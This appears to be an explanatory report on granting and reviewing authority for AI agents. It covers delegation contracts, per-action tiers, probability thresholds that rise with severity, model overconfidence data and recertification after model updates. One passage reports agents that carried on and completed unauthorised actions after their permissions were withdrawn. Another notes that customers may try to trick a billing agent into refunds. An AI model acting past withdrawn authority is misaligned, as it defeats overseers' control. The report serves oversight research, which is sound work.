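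An agent's reply about an invoice's status is easier to check and correct than its decision to waive a fee, though the two requests may look alike on the screen. Software can check the status against the ledger, and a second message can correct a mistake. Whether a customer deserves a waiver depends on the customer's circumstances and the company's policy, so software can't check that against the ledger. A promise to drop the fee is also awkward to take back. A thousand correct invoice replies are little evidence of good judgement about waivers. Even if the agent had that judgement, someone would still have to authorize it to spend the company's money.

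One message can contain both requests. A customer might write, "I've lost my job. Is my invoice overdue, and could you drop the fee?" Hardship is an escalation trigger, so the whole case goes to a person. Other triggers include conflicting records, signs of fraud, repeated complaints and low confidence. Ordinary software can detect a missing ledger match, but the hardship trigger works only if the agent or another program detects hardship in the message. The company should test the trigger on indirect messages such as "things have been tight since March", which might not set it off.

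The grant is reviewed again after a model update, a changed prompt, a new billing policy, a new data source or integration, an incident, or a shift in how often staff overrule the agent. Holmström doesn't specify how large that shift must be. Zeltser proposes a similar record for security teams and gives an example with a specific threshold: an agent that removes phishing e-mails could lose autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. Each of Zeltser's grants also has an expiry date. This is a sensible default, since an agent shouldn't keep its authority just because nobody had time to review it.

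Holmström considers a capable agent without a contract the most dangerous case, because its authority can grow without anyone deciding to extend it. For example, a company might add a one-click "send" button to the screen where the agent drafts replies, which makes it easy to approve them without checking them. Someone who uses AI to edit a memo and then checks the result needs no contract.

### Grading each action, and chains of agents

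*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) first has a team justify using an agent at all. In the paper's examples, a code-review agent fails this test because its steps are predictable and a simpler system would do. An agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes because it has to work across several systems and deal with many exceptions.

They then sort the agent's actions into three tiers. The discharge agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order, even if instructed to. Holmström's contract assigns one tier to a whole use and then lists permitted and prohibited actions. Assigning a tier to each action, as coding agents' permissions do, suits uneven competence better.

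The team must also commit in advance to a measurable benefit, such as 20% fewer delays or medication errors over 90 patients. This prevents the team from lowering the target later, but 90 patients are too few to measure errors well. If 10% of discharges previously had an error, a 20% reduction would mean about seven errors instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tomašev and colleagues consider agents that pass work to other agents, possibly at other companies. They give special weight to verifiability, or how easily someone can check a result. An agent should keep dividing a task until it can check each part. "Sort out this bill" is hard to check, but finding the invoice, matching the payment and calculating the balance are easy to check. If the only part left is deciding whether the customer deserves a waiver, that decision is a good one to give to a person.

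Suppose a traveller's assistant hires a booking agent, which hires a payment agent. The booking agent may pass on only the permissions needed for the payment, such as charging one card once. It checks the payment agent's work and sends the assistant a signed report. The assistant has to rely on these checks because it can't inspect the payment agent directly. Small misunderstandings can also accumulate. If each of five handovers preserves the traveller's intention 98% of the time, all five preserve it only about 90% of the time.

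Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to keep someone responsible. These are points in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. Software can't pay damages, so the first option works only if a company or an insurer will pay them.

One proposal is to give agents with good reputations more freedom, but an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy jobs. Separate credentials for each skill would help, provided the skills are defined narrowly enough.

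### A threshold that rises with severity

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action must match what the user meant, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and fall within the agent's authority. In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

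Software can check the fare, but it can't be certain what the employee meant. In the probabilistic version, the agent may therefore take action $a$ if

$$P(a\text{ meets all four conditions})\ge\alpha(R(a))$$

where $R(a)$ is the action's severity and $\alpha$ is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose $\alpha$, but a company could use Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking, $1-k/R$, where $k$ is the cost of asking a person and $R$ is the cost of a wrong action. Suppose asking costs $2, and a mistake would cost $20 when the agent holds a seat and $400 when it buys a non-refundable ticket. The agent could then hold the seat without asking if the probability that this is the right action is above 0.9. Armesto and Kolb reserve purchases for people, but a company that allowed them could require a probability above 0.995 for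 the ticket.

The agent estimates the chances of meeting the four conditions at 97%, 98%, 99% and 99%. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 93.2%.

| | Hold a seat | Buy the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a mistake | $20 | $400 |
| Required probability | 90% | 99.5% |
| Estimated probability | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Expected loss from acting | $1.37 | $27.33 |
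| Result | The agent acts | The agent asks |

If the conditions tend to fail together, the estimate could be as high as 97%, which is still too low for the purchase. To reach 99.5% with independent conditions, the agent would need to be almost 99.9% sure of each one.

Armesto and Kolb add rules for whole sequences of actions, because checking each action separately isn't enough. Ten rebookings that each add $190 to the fare all stay under the $200 limit, but together they add $1,900. An agent might also have permission to draft payments and to approve them, when nobody should do both for the same payment.

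### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model to estimate the chance that its own kind of agent had produced a correct solution.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
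| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Correcting the estimates against measured results can remove most of this overconfidence, and for the GPT model it nearly did. But the GPT model gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one only 58% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. After correction, most of its estimates would therefore be near 35%, and an agent that needed 90% to act would almost never act. Telling the models to look for bugs seemed to help Claude and Gemini distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, though the gains could be due to chance. It also raised the cost of each estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

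These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may judge their work better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes work toward agents that estimate, at every step, whether the whole task will succeed. A good estimate would let an agent hand over a task early. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the models' doubts were of little use without special training. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether it was succeeding or failing.

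An organisation can avoid some of this estimation, because ordinary software can look up permissions, fares and the age of a price quote. It then mainly has to estimate what the user meant, and past corrections can help with that. But showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets a 99.5% threshold takes about 600 cases in a row without a failure. Severe actions are often too rare to provide that many cases, so a person should usually approve them.

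### New powers bring new problems

Past cases are a good guide only if future cases resemble them. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a capable agent changes which cases arise. They call the range of actions open to an agent its "reach".

In one example, Alice and Bob each face a box and decide whether to open it. They have the same beliefs and want the same thing, but Alice can reach only three boxes, while Bob can reach those and two better ones. If every box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.90, so Alice should let Bob decide even though his judgement is no better than hers.

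In simplified form, let $p_i$ be the share of problems of type $i$ that a person would face and $q_i$ the share that the agent would face. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the average results that the person and the agent achieve on that type, delegation is worthwhile when

$$\sum_i q_i v_i\ge\sum_i p_i u_i$$

A test on the person's old cases measures $\sum_i p_i v_i$ instead, which has the wrong mix of problems for the agent.

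Making an AI more widely available can also raise its error rate. Once the billing agent replies instantly at any hour, customers may send it harder questions, and some people may try to trick it into giving refunds. If it errs on 1% of routine questions and 30% of unusual ones, and unusual questions grow from 5% to 20% of the total, its overall error rate rises from about 2.5% to 6.8%.

Herrmann and colleagues also show that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement with its values, while trusting it with a limited set can make sense despite real disagreement. Their proofs assume perfectly rational agents, which current models are not, but the argument about the range of decisions doesn't depend on that assumption. Herrmann and colleagues add that learning by trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

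In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that the user set a ceiling on an agent's authority when first granting it. Evidence of good performance can widen the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. For example, a thousand good refunds might raise a billing agent's limit from $10 to a ceiling of $50, but no higher. Zhang and Zhang propose this partly because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results and activity logs.

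### When the model changes

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares what the agent could do before and after a change, because retesting everything every time would be wasteful. By that standard, a small settings change that gives the agent access to a new database can matter more than a large change elsewhere. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that reopens only the permissions affected by a changed instruction. The software improved both safety and task success with three language models on two kinds of task.

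A new model is harder to deal with because it can affect everything the agent does. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial equipment, recommends keeping the model version fixed, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded faults at each update. Arora and colleagues would also retest whether the agent asks for help when it should, since a model can stop doing so even as it becomes more accurate.

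Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, ran a rare direct test of whether retesting is worthwhile. They studied small programs that zoom in on parts of a screen to help a model click in the right place. When a user moves from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, or from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5, someone has to decide which programs to keep. On one set of software, full retesting took about 350 requests per program, compared with 192 when the new model reread the views its predecessor had chosen.

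No program detectably switched from helping to harming, or the reverse, when the model changed. Keeping the old decisions gave the best possible result in three of four settings. In one of those three, full retesting reached only 79.3% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the old decisions, because it used only 12 applications and approved two programs that then did harm on other applications. In the fourth setting, full retesting reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the old decisions.

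The choice of software mattered more than the choice of model. The same programs raised accuracy by 10 to 18 points on one set of applications but left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 10 points on another. The results show that a small retest can lead to a good decision being replaced with a bad one. Retesting may still be necessary, since all the models came from one company and no result reversed.

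When authority is withdrawn, the change also has to take effect for agents that are already working. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), agents whose permissions changed without notice mostly carried on and did something unauthorised. When a GPT model could check its current status, its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2 in 36 runs. Running a check just before an action takes effect, with no way for the agent to skip it, would be safer still.

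### Who pays, and how narrow can a task class be?

Holmström names the people who should review a contract but doesn't estimate how much work this would take. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1% in each task class. It would need about 300 reviews per class that find no errors, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. Repeating these reviews across 20 classes for a new model every six weeks would take about 4,300 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs.

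Retesting a class pays for itself if

$$Vs>nt$$

where $V$ is the number of cases before the next model change, $s$ is the time the agent saves on each, $n$ is the number of reviews and $t$ is the time each review takes. If the agent saves four minutes per case, the class needs more than 375 cases. A company with 3,000 cases between updates could therefore support fewer than eight equal classes. Narrower classes hide fewer differences in competence, but each needs as many reviews as a broad one. Some rare tasks will stay with people because finding out whether the AI can do them costs too much.

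A company can reduce the cost by using automatic checks or keeping an old model for longer, though the tutorial on industrial equipment warns that cloud models may change without notice. A vendor could spread the cost over many customers, but it would be judging its own product, and its test cases might not resemble each customer's work.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that some small, low-risk tasks should skip elaborate checks. They also worry that safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users left to rely on unchecked agents. They propose compulsory checks for some types of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. These checks would protect poorer users but might raise the price they pay.

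### Little evidence so far

Nobody has yet shown that any of these four frameworks improves decisions in a working organisation. Holmström offers arguments and examples, as do Tomašev and colleagues. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and call for trials. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that builds related software, offer hypotheses and experimental designs. Utah's phased reviews and coding agents' separate permissions show that organisations can grant authority in steps, but they don't show whether a written contract adds anything.

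A company could test this by giving some teams a contract and letting others rely on their usual settings, with the same agent and similar work. It could then compare the teams on two of Armesto and Kolb's measures: how often the agent takes unauthorised actions without asking, and how often it asks when it doesn't need to. It would need both, since an agent that asked about everything would score perfectly on the first. It should also count the hours staff spend writing and renewing the contracts.
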